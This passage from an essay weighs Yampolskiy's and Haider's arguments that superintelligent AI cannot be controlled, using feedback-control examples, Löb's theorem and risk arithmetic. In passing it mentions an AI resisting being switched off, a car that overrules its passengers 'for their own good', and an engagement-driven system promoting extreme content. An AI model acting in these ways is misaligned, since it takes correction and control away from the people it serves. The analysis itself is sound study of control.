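Proving that an AI system will do no harm is much harder. A program's text determines which numbers it can output, but the harm those numbers cause also depends on the world. Yampolskiy quotes Jilk, who argues that people lack a complete physical model linking an agent's actions to their consequences. Jilk thinks limiting an AI to approved actions would be only "marginally more feasible" than proving the whole system safe. Such a limit is easy to enforce in the heater program because the dangerous outputs are easy to list, but nobody has such a list for a system that writes messages to people.

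### Where feedback fails

Feedback fails if measurements arrive too late. If they reach the operator of the doubling machine three steps late, each measurement error doubles four times, and the machine may be 0.016 from its target. If they are nine steps late, it may be 1.024 away, no better than a forecast ten steps ahead. A controller therefore has to forecast far enough ahead to cover the delay, but no further. The delay can last decades. Asbestos can cause cancer so long after someone breathes it in that, by the time the illness shows the exposure was dangerous, ending the exposure no longer helps that person. Feedback is also impossible if nobody measures the relevant quantity.

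Corrections can also be too weak. Suppose the operator can move the doubling machine by at most 0.01 after each doubling. An error of 0.009 shrinks to 0.008, 0.006 and 0.002, and then the operator can remove it. An error of 0.011, only 0.002 larger, grows to 0.012, 0.014 and 0.018 even if the operator applies the largest correction every time.

Feedback responds to errors that have already happened, so it cannot help if the first serious error is fatal. Yampolskiy argues that people will have many attempts at controlling simpler AI systems but only one at controlling a superintelligence that improves itself. If so, they would need to know in advance that their design worked. No theorem about prediction can establish whether they will get only one attempt, because that depends on how such systems develop and how much damage an early failure does.

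Feedback can also work perfectly and still produce a bad result if its target is wrong. If a thermometer reads five degrees too high, a good thermostat will keep the room five degrees too cold. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to keep people on a website. It may promote extreme content because that attracts more attention, and making the system better at reaching its goal would make this worse.

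### Haider's definition of complete control

Haider argues that complete control over superintelligent AI is impossible. Complete control here means fully predicting the AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario.

Prediction and control can each exist without the other. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but cannot prevent it. The heater program always stays within its limit even if nobody can predict its output. Haider's definition of control requires full prediction, so it counts every unpredictable system as uncontrolled, however safely the system behaves. The important question is whether people could ensure safety without full prediction.

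Most of Haider's arguments address safety directly. One comes from a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, who used the halting problem to prove that no algorithm can check every AI for harm. Like Rice's theorem, their proof covers only arbitrary programs, as Yampolskiy himself points out.

Another argument uses Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Haider imagines an AI called Deep Thought 1 that acts only if it can prove that the consequences will be good. If it built a more powerful successor, Deep Thought 2, it could not fully predict the successor's actions. It could approve the successor by assuming that everything the successor proves is true, but the theorem prevents it from justifying that assumption. The theorem doesn't prevent Deep Thought 1 from proving narrower claims, such as that the successor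 never sends more than a certain amount of power to a motor.

Haider also argues that nobody can write down a complete moral code for an AI, and that an AI may resist being switched off if its goals give it a reason to. These are serious problems, but people would face them even with a fully predictable AI, because they come from giving it the wrong goals and having weak ways to correct it. Neither argument has been proven to hold for every AI design. Haider concludes that people should aim to reduce risk to a manageable level and accept a small chance of error, which assumes that partial control is possible.

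### Yampolskiy's case against controllability

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the side of the road |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
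| Delegated | Does not wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from exercise |

He claims to prove that none of the four can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty. Against explicit control, he imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. So no machine can follow every order. But this order fails because it contradicts itself, and a passenger can still make the car stop, turn or slow down. The paradox would also apply to a very simple, completely predictable machine.

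Yampolskiy's more serious argument is about who makes the decisions. If a car obeys every order, it will drive into a crowd when told to, but if it overrules its passengers for their own good, they no longer control it. He concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". This conflict is real at the two extremes, but unpredictability does not cause it, and people accept compromises in between, such as a car that has a speed limiter but otherwise obeys its driver. Yampolskiy accepts that a less capable AI system with some autonomy could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

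He also considers the objection that Rice's theorem does not stop researchers from designing a particular AI to be safe. He answers that they probably won't. About 100 researchers might attend a safety workshop at a machine-learning conference with 10,000 participants. He calculates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, the chance that the first general AI had safety built into its design would be at most about 9%. This treats the first developer as a random draw from the people at a conference. The conclusion also depends on how many people work on safety, which could change, so the argument gives a reason to worry about current practice but does not show that designing a safe AI is impossible.

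The disagreement is then about how much risk is acceptable. Yampolskiy writes that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". A small risk matters more when the possible loss is human extinction, especially if the risk recurs every year. A 1% annual chance of catastrophe becomes about 63% over a century, while a 0.01% annual chance becomes about 1%. Most people would regard these two futures very differently. Proofs that nobody can reduce the risk to zero apply to both, so they cannot show which one people would face.
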